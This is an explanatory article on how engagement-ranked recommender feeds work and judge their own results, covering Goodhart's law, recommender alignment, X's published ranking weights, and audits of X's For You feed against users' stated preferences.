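# Recommender systems that optimise predicted likes and evaluate their own results in real time

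## How a feed predicts engagement and judges its own results

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses and orders the items each user of a service sees. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. Recommenders exist because there is too much to look at. A chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, soon contains more posts than anyone has time to view. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) cites Instagram's own figure that by 2016, before it began ranking its feed, users were missing 70 per cent of the posts in it.

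The large social platforms rank items mainly by predicted engagement, which means recorded actions such as a like, a reply, a share, a click or time spent viewing. The platform shows each user the items it predicts they are most likely to act on, records what they do, and uses that record both to improve its predictions and to judge how well the ranking works. Engagement is a proxy for what users value, which is harder to measure. People have long disputed how good a proxy it is. Supporters can point to experiments in which people with engagement-ranked feeds usually kept coming back more than people with chronological ones.

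### One pass of the loop

A social media platform may hold billions of posts, too many to assess one by one while someone waits for the app to load. A fast, rough program therefore first selects a few hundred candidates. It can be rough because the posts are ranked later.

A slower model then estimates the probability that this user will like, reply to, share or keep watching each candidate. It bases the estimate on how similar users responded to similar posts. Users count as similar mainly if they have engaged with the same things before; age, language and location matter most for new users, who have no history yet. Narayanan calculates that a person who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years, skipping half the videos, generates data on more than half a million videos. According to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), two simple measures often predict engagement best: how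 often this user has engaged with similar items, and how often everyone else has engaged with this one.

Individual predictions are still poor. Users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The system works because small differences in probability add up over millions of users.

Next the software combines the predictions into one score:

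$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid u,i)$$

Here *u* is the user, *i* the item, and *a* runs over the possible actions. *P* is the predicted probability of an action, and *w* is its weight, which determines how much the action counts. People usually set the weights by hand (X, formerly Twitter, has published a set), and they strongly affect the ranking. In an invented example, a like has weight 1 and a reply weight 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. A provocative remark has a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. The remark ranks first, though the user is four times as likely to like the photo. If the reply weight were 2, the photo would rank first, with a score of 0.22 against 0.13.

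The software then limits how many posts come from one author, pushes down suspected spam, and adds some unfamiliar material to find out whether the user likes it. The platform shows the top items, logs what the user does with them, and uses the log to train the next version of the model. On TikTok, a click can affect the model within minutes.

However, the log contains responses only to posts that the system displayed. If the model underestimates someone's interest in woodworking and the system never shows them posts about it, no new data arrive to correct the mistake. Even for displayed posts, engineers have to separate a user's interest from the general habit of paying more attention to whatever is at the top. What the system shows therefore shapes the data from which it learns what to show next. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*,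 draws this feedback loop as a cycle from behaviour to data, algorithm, exposure and back to behaviour.

### Retraining and A/B tests

Platforms judge a ranking by the behaviour it produced, and they do so in two quite different places.

One way a feed judges its own results is through automatic retraining. Every post the feed displayed becomes an example, and whatever the user did with it serves as the correct answer. If the model gave a kind of post a 2 per cent chance of a reply and users replied 5 per cent of the time, training raises the next estimate. This makes the model better at predicting actions, but it doesn't measure whether replying was pleasant or irritating. Narayanan imagines a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder to get a flu shot, then lingers on an angry video, enjoying it at the time and regretting it later. The training data would still record the angry video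 as more successful than the reminder.

The other is the A/B test, in which people decide whether to adopt a change. Engineers give the change to a random subset of users and compare their behaviour with that of everyone else. If the chosen metrics go up, the change usually ships. These metrics may measure engagement, but Cunningham argues that company leaders care more about retention, meaning whether users return over weeks and months, which they often track as daily active users. He thinks they would give up a good deal of engagement for more retention. Individual teams still often receive short-term engagement targets because engagement is easier to measure.

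Retention is the better test of the two, and it catches some mistakes. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. But a platform makes many changes in a year and can run only a few tests that long. If a user gradually stops using the app over six months because it has done nothing for them, engineers will struggle to tell which change was responsible. Comparing users with a control group fails altogether when a feed harms people other than the user, for example by spreading election falsehoods that its readers enjoy, because the control group lives in the same society and is exposed to the same harm.

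*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a subtler difficulty. The platform in the model wants only to make users happy, and the user has two selves. After each item, the impulsive self moves on to the next one with probability *p*. Otherwise the reflective self decides, and it leaves once it has had enough. After each item, it still wants more with probability *q*. Items are worth *v* on average to the reflective self until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Each item also takes up time that would have been worth *W* to the user elsewhere. An average session therefore contains 1/(1−*q*) useful items and *p*/(1−*p*) surplus ones.

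Some illustrative numbers, with *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, show what this does to an A/B test:

| Feed | Useful items | Surplus items | Session length | Net benefit to user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (*q* = 0.90, *p* = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More to enjoy (*q* ≈ 0.92, *p* = 0.5) | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Harder to put down (*q* = 0.90, *p* = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still (*q* = 0.90, *p* = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

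The two middle feeds produce sessions of equal length, so an engineer scoring the test on session length would ship either, although one leaves the user better off and the other takes away three quarters of the benefit. Retention doesn't distinguish them either, because a visit is still worth making in both cases. The user stops opening the app only in the last row, where they foresee a loss. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

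The model shows that a platform that isn't trying to exploit anyone could still go wrong in this way if it assumes that people's behaviour reflects their preferences. The model is simplified, and it doesn't show how common this failure is.

### What users value

"What users value" can mean several things. Suppose a man spends forty minutes late one night watching clips of people arguing about football. His revealed preference is what his behaviour suggests he wants, in this case the next clip. His stated preference is what he says he wants, and if a pop-up asks whether he would like more such clips, he may well say yes. The next morning, tired, he may judge that he would rather have slept. His long-run welfare depends on whether a year of such evenings makes his life better or worse, and he could be mistaken about that even after careful thought.

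Platforms collect plenty of evidence about how people scroll and much less about whether they think the time was well spent. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were "worth your time", and YouTube asks some viewers how satisfied they are. *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a 2020 workshop of researchers and platform staff, reports that such surveys run into trouble because people don't open an app to fill in forms, they tire of questions, and those who answer differ from those who don't. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) suggest getting people's considered judgement by showing them a summary of their past month's use and asking, after some reflection, how happy they are with it. Parts of the industry have used versions of this, called "the regret test".

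Users' stated preferences are not always more wholesome than their behaviour. Cunningham reports that platforms have often asked users about abusive, partisan or otherwise sensitive content, hoping for disapproval, and found fairly positive attitudes. Even a sincere request may conflict with the user's welfare. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) raises the case of someone with an eating disorder who wants dieting videos. If research indicates that the videos make such a person worse, refusing to recommend them would put welfare above autonomy and require the platform to infer an illness that the user never disclosed.

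Kleinberg and colleagues reasonably chose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones in their model. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) criticise most research on recommenders for making no explicit choice. They argue that the field justifies recommendations by saying that they satisfy preferences, but has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related.

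### Goodhart's law and the best-looking item

Even if we settle on one meaning of value and have a proxy that tracks it fairly well, ranking by the proxy still causes problems, which get worse as the selection gets stricter. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

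Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect. In the adversarial kind, other people learn what the metric rewards and produce it, as publishers do with headlines. In the causal kind, acting on the metric changes its relationship to the goal. In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. The regressional kind arises from noise alone, and they call it unavoidable for any inexact metric. For example, height correlates with basketball ability, but MIRI's *New paper* (2018), which announces the work, notes that a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well as the best player who is six foot three.

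The arithmetic is worth doing. Let each item have a true value *V*, and let the proxy be *V* plus an independent error *E*. Both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Given a proxy score *s*, the expected true value is

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+E=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

which is a special case of a formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a paper on the learned scoring models that developers use to train language models. Now take 1,000 items and pick the one with the highest score. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, by the methods in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. If *V* and *E* both have variance 1, the proxy has variance 2, and the top score is about 3.24 × √2, or 4.6. Half of that, about 2.3, is expected to be value. The rest is luck.

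If the error variance rises to 4, the proxy gets worse and its variance rises to 5. The top score is then about 3.24 × √5, or 7.2, but the winner's expected value is only a fifth of that, about 1.4. A worse proxy therefore gives the winner a higher score and a lower expected value. This happens even when no one cheats. The errors average zero over the whole pool but not among the winners, because lucky errors helped them win.

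Engagement ranking's 1.4 is still well above the zero that a random pick would give, though a perfect measure would give 3.24. Selecting on a noisy proxy helps in this example, but by much less than the scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount each score for its expected error.

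If a feed ranks both pools together by raw score, 1,000 items with small errors and 1,000 with large ones, the winner will nearly always come from the noisy pool. Its expected value is 1.4, while an item worth 2.3 sits below it. Discounting the noisy scores would reverse the order, but engineers would need to know which kinds of item have large errors, and an engagement log contains scores without the true values. Cunningham's discussion of quality suggests that the errors are larger for factual claims than for jokes and pictures, because engagement measures immediate appeal and a reader can't judge a claim's truth at a glance.

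Very large errors can also be more common than a normal distribution predicts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on how often such errors occur, which is described by the tail of the error distribution. With normal errors, the proxy loses its usefulness among the top items extremely slowly. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top items, and optimising the proxy further does harm. Their rough rule for thick-tailed errors is that even a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal doesn't justify selecting more narrowly than the top 14 per cent. A feed that picks a few dozen posts from millions is far more selective than that. Whether engagement errors have such tails is an empirical question.

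### From star ratings to behaviour

Early recommenders predicted the ratings people chose to give, rather than their behaviour. GroupLens, one of the earliest, appeared in the mid-1990s on Usenet, then the internet's main discussion forum. Readers rated posts with a single keystroke, and the system predicted which others they would rate highly. Netflix's early system used star ratings. In 2006 the company released 100 million of them, from half a million users, and offered a million dollars for the most accurate predictions. The winning entries relied on matrix factorisation, which assigns each film a set of hidden attributes and each user a matching set of tastes, and multiplies the two to predict a rating.

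Most people, however, don't take the trouble to rate things. Amazon had been recommending products based on purchases since the late 1990s ("customers who bought this also bought that"), and by the mid-2000s Google News was choosing stories based on click history. Social platforms followed in the 2010s. YouTube's researchers explained in a 2016 paper, quoted by Narayanan, that they had thumbs and surveys but trained on watches because watches were orders of magnitude more numerous. On TikTok, which launched that year, users don't select videos, and the main signal is how long they take to swipe each one away. Each step brought more data and required less deliberation from users. Lerman argues that this biases what the models learn, because fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered choices and easier to predict.

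### A standard example in AI alignment

Alignment research studies how to make an AI system do what people want when its designers can only give it an objective they can write down. Much of that work concerns future systems with general intelligence, but Jonathan Stray (2020) pointed out in *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics* that narrow systems already in use have alignment problems too. Recommenders were the obvious case because they serve billions of people and their objective is an explicit formula. Early systems that maximised clicks had also failed in a way anyone could recognise, filling up with clickbait, which, in the Partnership on AI's phrase, "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks".

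In 2021, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues defined the recommender alignment problem as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. These groups can disagree, which makes the problem harder than serving one person's wishes. Some of this misalignment is surely a conflict of interest, because feeds serve their owners' revenue. But the well-meaning platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model fails without any profit motive, and public broadcasters such as the BBC also rely on engagement in their recommendations. In their 2021 paper, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues also describe the evidence that recommenders create "filter bubbles" as weak.

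The same paper found that when companies notice a bad outcome, they tend to define it, train a classifier to detect it, and adjust the ranking. This has worked for clickbait, among other problems, but it tends to start late and may create a new problem. For example, a platform that optimises for time in the app instead of clicks gets less clickbait but risks more compulsive use.

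## X: the published formula that ranks the For You feed

X opens by default on a feed named For You, which mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers. A second feed, Following, leaves out the strangers' posts. X is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code. It first did so in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter. In January 2026 it released the code of a rebuilt system, which it added to in May and August. The August release included the weights, so anyone can now assume predictions for two posts and work out by hand which one X would rank higher.

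### From a few thousand posts to 35

When a user opens the feed, two main programs look for posts. Thunder keeps recent posts from across X in memory and returns those by accounts the user follows. Phoenix retrieval searches for posts by accounts the user doesn't follow. According to the documentation that X (2026) published with the May code, one neural network turns the user's details and past engagement into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each post. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the August code, puts the total from both programs at a few thousand posts per request. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

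The posts that remain all go to one ranking model, also called Phoenix. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Phoenix reads the record of what a user has liked, replied to and shared, and predicts what that user will do with each candidate post, much as a chatbot reads text and predicts the next word. The May documentation lists fifteen predictions, including a like, a reply, a repost, a follow and dwell (lingering on the post). Four of the fifteen are rejections: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the August code, some of which are amounts, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

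X combines the predictions in the usual weighted sum. Likes, replies and shares have positive weights, and the four rejections have negative ones.

Phoenix scores each post independently of the others. Transformers normally use a mechanism called attention to let every part of the input influence every other part. X blocks attention between candidate posts but lets each one draw on the user's history. A post therefore gets the same score whichever other posts are in the batch, so X can store and reuse the score. According to JOPR, X keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes. If the user refreshes the feed within that time and at least 500 are still available, X ranks from the stored scores instead of running the search and the model again.

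The formula scores each post separately, so it can't account for someone who enjoys one angry post about a football manager but is sick of the subject by the fifth. X deals with repetition afterwards, using fixed rules. The first post by an author keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third about 44 per cent, and so on down to a minimum of 25 per cent. A later step spreads out posts that resemble one another.

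Other rules change the scores after the sum. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 unless it is an original post, rather than a reply or repost, by an account the user follows. If a post's predicted rejections outweigh everything else, its score drops into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a positive balance. X may also lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place to find out whether people like it. The software finally selects 50 posts and shows 35, keeping 15 spare to replace any that the final safety checks remove.

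X says in its documentation that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That is a fair description of how Phoenix makes its predictions, since engineers no longer specify which facts about a post should matter, but not of the whole ranking. How much the predictions count also depends on the 0.75, the 25 per cent minimum and all the weights, which are constants in a configuration file.

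### The weights

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the August release, lists the main weights. They match the rounded figures that Social Media Today took from Business Insider's reading of the code. The right-hand column below adds a calculation of how likely an action must be to move a post's score by 0.1.

| Predicted action | Weight | Probability that moves the score by 0.1 |
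| --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 20% |
| Repost | 1 | 10% |
| Follow the author | 4 | 2.5% |
| Reply, quote or send by direct message | 5 | 2% |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.5% |
| Block the author | −31.2 | 0.32% |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.23% |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | 0.17% |
| Report the post | −234 | 0.04% |

JOPR found that a further weight raises the reply term's weight from 5 to 20 when the user and the author follow each other and the post is an original. This bonus is proportional to how likely the user is to reply, so it does little for a friend's post that the user is unlikely to answer.

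The 2023 formula favoured replies much more heavily. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) reports that a like counted for half a retweet, as in 2026, but a reply counted for 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered counted for 75. The ratio of the reply weight to the like weight has since fallen from 54 to 10, or to 40 between people who follow each other. These ratios compare only the weights, and the model that produces the probabilities has also changed, so they don't show that replies now have a fifth of their former influence. Twitter also changed the 2023 weights at least once within days of publishing them.

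The rebuilt system changed how X predicts engagement, but it still ranks posts by predicted engagement. Messing and Narayanan, who examined the 2023 release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, both describe a formula that multiplied predicted probabilities. The likes and replies a post had actually received were among the thousands of signals the model used to make those predictions. This conflicts with the account of Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). He said that the old formula added up actual likes and replies, and that only the new one uses predictions.

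Dwell time is new to the formula, however. Narayanan saw no sign of it in the 2023 version and was glad, because people linger on trashy posts that they would never like or share. The August code gives 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. A post that someone is expected to view for 30 seconds therefore gets 0.12, slightly more than for a 20 per cent chance of a like, although JOPR warns that the way the model scales its outputs could change the real effect. X seems to want to make more use of viewing time. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported in October that the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading.

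X also sometimes places a survey at the twelfth position in the feed, but the weights that Antipov and Social Media Today list apply only to actions, not to survey answers. Of those actions, only the four rejections are direct evidence of whether the user was glad to have seen a post.

### Two posts

Suppose that a user follows two people. One posts a picture of a new puppy (A), which the user has a 20 per cent chance of liking and a 1 per cent chance of answering. The other posts that anyone who keeps a dog in a flat is cruel (B). The user has a 2 per cent chance of liking that and a 6 per cent chance of answering. If we ignore every other action for the moment, the August weights give

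$$A = 0.20\times 0.5 + 0.01\times 5 = 0.15$$

$$B = 0.02\times 0.5 + 0.06\times 5 = 0.31$$

The provocative post wins by a wide margin. Under the 2023 weights its lead would have been much larger, at 1.63 against 0.37.

Now suppose the user might also tap "not interested" on B, but would never do so on A. If the probability of that tap is 0.002, B's score drops by 0.086 to 0.224, and B still ranks first. If it is 0.004, B's score falls to 0.137 and A ranks first. The order changes when the probability passes 0.0037.

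The negative weights can therefore push down posts that the user would dislike, which is their purpose according to X. But they also make the ranking depend on accurately predicting something that rarely happens. An error of 0.2 percentage points in predicting "not interested" moves the score as far as an error of 17 percentage points in predicting a like. The problem is worse if annoyed users don't give negative feedback. If someone replies angrily to B and then scrolls on, the model gets a reply to learn from but no record of a rejection.

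The threshold also depends on who wrote the posts and when the user opens the app. X has changed its weights several times since August. By early December, a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (Mick, 2026), a thread by a user who reads each release of the code with Claude's help. The table applies the different settings to the same two posts.

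| Setting | Score of A | Score of B before rejections | P("not interested") above which B loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August weights, user follows both authors | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.37% |
| Same, but B's author is a stranger | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.25% |
| August weights, both authors also follow the user | 0.30 | 1.21 | 2.1% |
| December weights, reply weight still 5 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.22% |

If the model puts the chance of "not interested" at 0.3 per cent, B would have come first in August and A would come first in December, with no change in the posts or the user. The bonus for mutual follows has a larger effect in the other direction. With it, a provocative post from a friend can still come first at a risk of rejection more than five times as high.

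### Why one report doesn't cancel 468 likes

Soon after the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct this. As Antipov reports, they explained that the weights multiply the probability that one particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. A post with 10,000 likes gets no points for them in this sum, though those likes may help raise the predicted probability that the next viewer will like it too.

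X says in the comment that the negative weights are so large because the probability of a report is, on average, more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like. If a post has a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 0.005 per cent chance of a report, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012. With a weight of −1, the report would subtract only 0.00005. Even with a weight 468 times as large as that of likes, predicted reports typically subtract less than half of what predicted likes add.

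The weights therefore don't directly show how much X values each action. A copied link has a weight of 20 partly because few people copy links, and perhaps partly because X wants posts to spread to other apps. Separating the two reasons would require knowing how common each action is. Advice to creators that a copied link is "worth" 40 likes doesn't account for this.

The idea that a group could bury a post by reporting it together rests on the same misunderstanding. According to X's comments, a rejection mainly affects what people with similar behaviour see, and it counts for ranking only if the post reached the person in the home feed. People who follow a link from a group chat to report a post should therefore have little effect on its ranking. JOPR cautions that coordinated reports could still influence moderation or other systems outside the formula.

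### What outsiders can check

Researchers have complained about each release, and their complaints have changed as X has published more. In 2023 Narayanan thought the formula was the most important part of the release, because no major platform had published one before. He also noted that it wasn't in the code, because platforms change their weights too often to keep them there, so Twitter had to publish them separately. The trained models and the user data behind them were missing, and without those outsiders couldn't tell why a given user saw a given post. Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation*, reported similar objections from other critics. Messing added that most researchers couldn't afford the obvious alternative of an outside audit, because Twitter had just raised the price of access to its data to half a million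 dollars a year.

That code did show part of how Twitter judged its own changes. Engineers had built measures of Musk's own experience of the site and fed them into the system that ran A/B tests. They had similar measures for lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, later said in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that earlier versions had revealed preferences for Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republicans. But Messing reads the party measures as a check on whether a change affected both sides equally. He still thought this check could influence which safety features Twitter released, because conservative accounts shared more misinformation and a rule against it would affect them more. Twitter deleted the code for these measures soon after people noticed it.

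The January 2026 release was in some ways less informative than the 2023 one. X withheld the weights "for security reasons" and included neither a trained model nor the training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the release pretended to be transparent but made real auditing impossible. Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks to test other ways of ranking, couldn't reproduce the feed because he had the code to run a model but not the trained model itself. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon wanted the training data above all, since a model that learns from biased data may stay biased regardless of the surrounding code.

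Wiedemann argued that Musk no longer needs to ask programmers to write a political preference into the code, because a model trained on engagement will learn that insults and outrage attract replies, and that populist and right-wing accounts produce more of both. Any slant would then be in the model's learned parameters, where reading the code would not reveal it. This is plausible, but the January code is not enough to confirm or refute it.

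X has since met some of these objections. In May it added a small trained version of Phoenix that anyone can run. In August it published the weights, the code that trains and runs the full model, and the rules that hide or restrict posts, which had been largely missing in 2023. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, told TechCrunch that the aim was to let outsiders audit and criticise the ranking, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*. Some researchers, whom X did not name, saw the code before its release. X also began testing Under the Hood, a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited the reach of their posts.

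The objection about data still stands. X supplied synthetic data and reduced versions of the model for experiments, but withheld its users' records and the model trained on them. It has a good reason, since publishing them would expose what millions of people have read and liked. But Narayanan argues that data matter much more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data. If he's right, Lazzaroni can now build a feed with the same structure as X's and still not know whether it behaves the same way.

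The public code also lacks some settings. In November X introduced labels for posts that fish for replies, which may cancel their predicted-reply points, but Mick couldn't find the final switch and guessed that it was on. He also found a rule, built but switched off, that would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70 per cent for "negativity", X's term for drawing unusually many reposts or link clicks relative to likes.

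Still, outsiders can now see the weights change, which they couldn't do in January. By Mick's record, the penalty for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two increases are exactly 10 per cent, which suggests that people are adjusting the number by hand and checking the results. The repeated increases also suggest that they keep finding the penalty too small, though X might have raised it for other reasons, such as a change in how the model estimates rejections.

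Knowing a weight doesn't tell anyone how much it changes what people see. In 2023 the code doubled the scores of paying subscribers' posts for people who didn't follow them and quadrupled them for followers. Narayanan warned against concluding that subscribers reached two to four times as many people, because the feedback loop between users and the ranking may make the final effect smaller or larger than the multiplier. He wrote that only Twitter could know the size of the effect, and only if it had run an A/B test. Outsiders who want to know what the feed amplifies have to measure its output, as researchers did in the August study that Bonk (2026) covered in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*.

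## X: two audits comparing the feed with what users say they value

Two teams measured what X's ranking amplifies by comparing it with posts from the accounts each user follows, and then checked the ranking against users' own answers. Smitha Milli's team asked people in 2023 whether they wanted to see particular posts. Ziv Epstein's team asked people in 2024 about general principles, such as tradition and caring for others. Both teams found that the ranking departed from users' answers, though Milli's team found this only for political posts.

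### Ten posts from each feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the data for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* between 11 and 27 February 2023, when X was still called Twitter. They recruited 806 Americans who used the site at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts in the feed Twitter ranked for them. The extension covered the page while it worked, so participants couldn't read the posts in advance. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts the participant followed. On average, 2.35 of the ten posts appeared in both sets.

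The participants then went through all the posts from both feeds, mixed together in random order. They rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy each author seemed, and how the post made them feel. If they considered a post political, they also judged whether its author was attacking the other side, and whether it made them think better or worse of the left and the right. They also said whether they wanted to be shown posts like it, answering yes, no or indifferent. People could take part up to four times, and they completed 1,730 surveys in total.

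Earlier studies had found that emotional posts attract more engagement, but this may be because people follow emotional accounts. Comparing the ranking with a chronological feed controls for whom people follow. However, someone might follow a sharp-tongued columnist and like the sharpest columns best, so a ranking that moved those columns to the top would be giving the user what they wanted. Asking users about each post tests this possibility.

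The averages below come from the supplement to the team's preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023). Emotions are scored from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), feelings about the other side from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and answers about wanting a post from −1 (no) to 1 (yes). Non-political posts count as zero on the political questions, which pulls those averages toward zero.

| Participants' judgement | Chronological | Ranked | Effect in standard deviations |
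| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Author's anger, all posts | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political posts | 1.13 | 1.44 | +0.75 |
| Author attacks the other side, share of all posts | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger, all posts | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness, all posts | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
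| Reader wants such posts, political posts | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

The standard deviation here measures how much chronological feeds differed from one user to the next. For the author's anger, 0.47 standard deviations is about a fifth of a step on the five-step scale. The average author in both feeds seemed less than slightly angry. Of the political posts that Twitter's ranking chose, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed, and 46 per cent were hostile to the other side, compared with 38 per cent.

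The ranked feed made readers feel all four emotions more strongly, including anger. The team had expected it to make them happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention and people presumably come back to what cheers them up. A ranking can evidently do well in a platform's own tests and still make its readers angrier.

The answers about wanting posts are milder than the paper's title might suggest. Participants slightly preferred the ranked posts to the newest-first ones overall. They wanted the ranked political posts less than the newest-first ones, but the drop is equivalent to about six or seven posts in a hundred moving from "yes" to "indifferent", and they still said yes to Twitter's political picks far more often than no. The result is striking because Twitter's A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the ranking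 was a success by revealed preference but barely an improvement by stated preference.

The result doesn't seem to depend on who judged the posts. Milli and colleagues had GPT-4 label the same posts for anger, partisanship and hostility, and its labels showed the same pattern. The sample is a weaker point, because 77 per cent of participants leaned left and they were younger than Twitter users overall. However, the ranking showed both left-leaning and right-leaning participants more partisan and hostile posts.

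The comparison may also understate the effect of ranking. Over time, users follow accounts that the ranked feed introduced to them, and authors learn to write the kind of post it promotes. Both habits would make the chronological feed resemble the ranked one. On the other hand, participants rated each side right after reading a post, so their ratings may reflect brief irritation rather than a lasting change of opinion.

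### Ranking the same posts by what users wanted

The team also used the survey answers to simulate a different feed. They took the roughly twenty posts each participant had rated, scored a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. The new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

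Much of this improvement came from removing posts by users' political opponents. These made up 16 per cent of political posts in Twitter's ranked feed, compared with 11 per cent in the chronological feed, and users tended to say they didn't want them. A Democrat might reject a post mocking Democrats but want one mocking Republicans. The simulated feed therefore contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side than Twitter's did, but about as many on the other side. Participants felt no differently about either side after reading its posts than after reading Twitter's.

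Ranking by stated preference therefore does not necessarily reduce division. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with work on Facebook by Amanda Agan and others, who found that engagement ranking favoured people of the user's own race or religion and that ranking by stated preference reduced this bias. Perhaps people who would be ashamed to favour their own race are comfortable favouring their own party, even on reflection.

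Breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility, instead of at random, removed a great deal of hostile content without the side effect of showing people more of their own side. The effect was large because ties were common. An average answer of about 0.5 means that at least half the posts got a yes. Many users therefore had nearly enough welcome posts to fill the feed, or more than enough. The change didn't make the feed match stated preferences any less closely, because it only chose between posts that the user had rated equally.

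Nobody scrolled through either simulated feed, so the experiment can't show whether people would have come back to one. The pool of posts was also tiny, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half of it. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

### Nineteen values

People may want to see a post for reasons that have little to do with their principles. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether X promotes posts that express what users say matters in life. In September and October 2024, shortly before the presidential election, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The participants completed a survey based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of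 19 basic values, which includes tradition, caring, hedonism and humility. A browser extension then saved their For You and Following feeds, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed.

To measure amplification, the researchers looked only at posts by accounts the user followed, so their estimates don't cover posts from strangers. They estimated how expressing a value changed a post's chances of being promoted into For You. In an invented example, if 30 of every 100 posts about tradition made it into For You, and 20 of every 100 about caring, X would be amplifying tradition relative to caring, however many posts of each kind the followed accounts had written. The researchers used a regression because one post can express several values.

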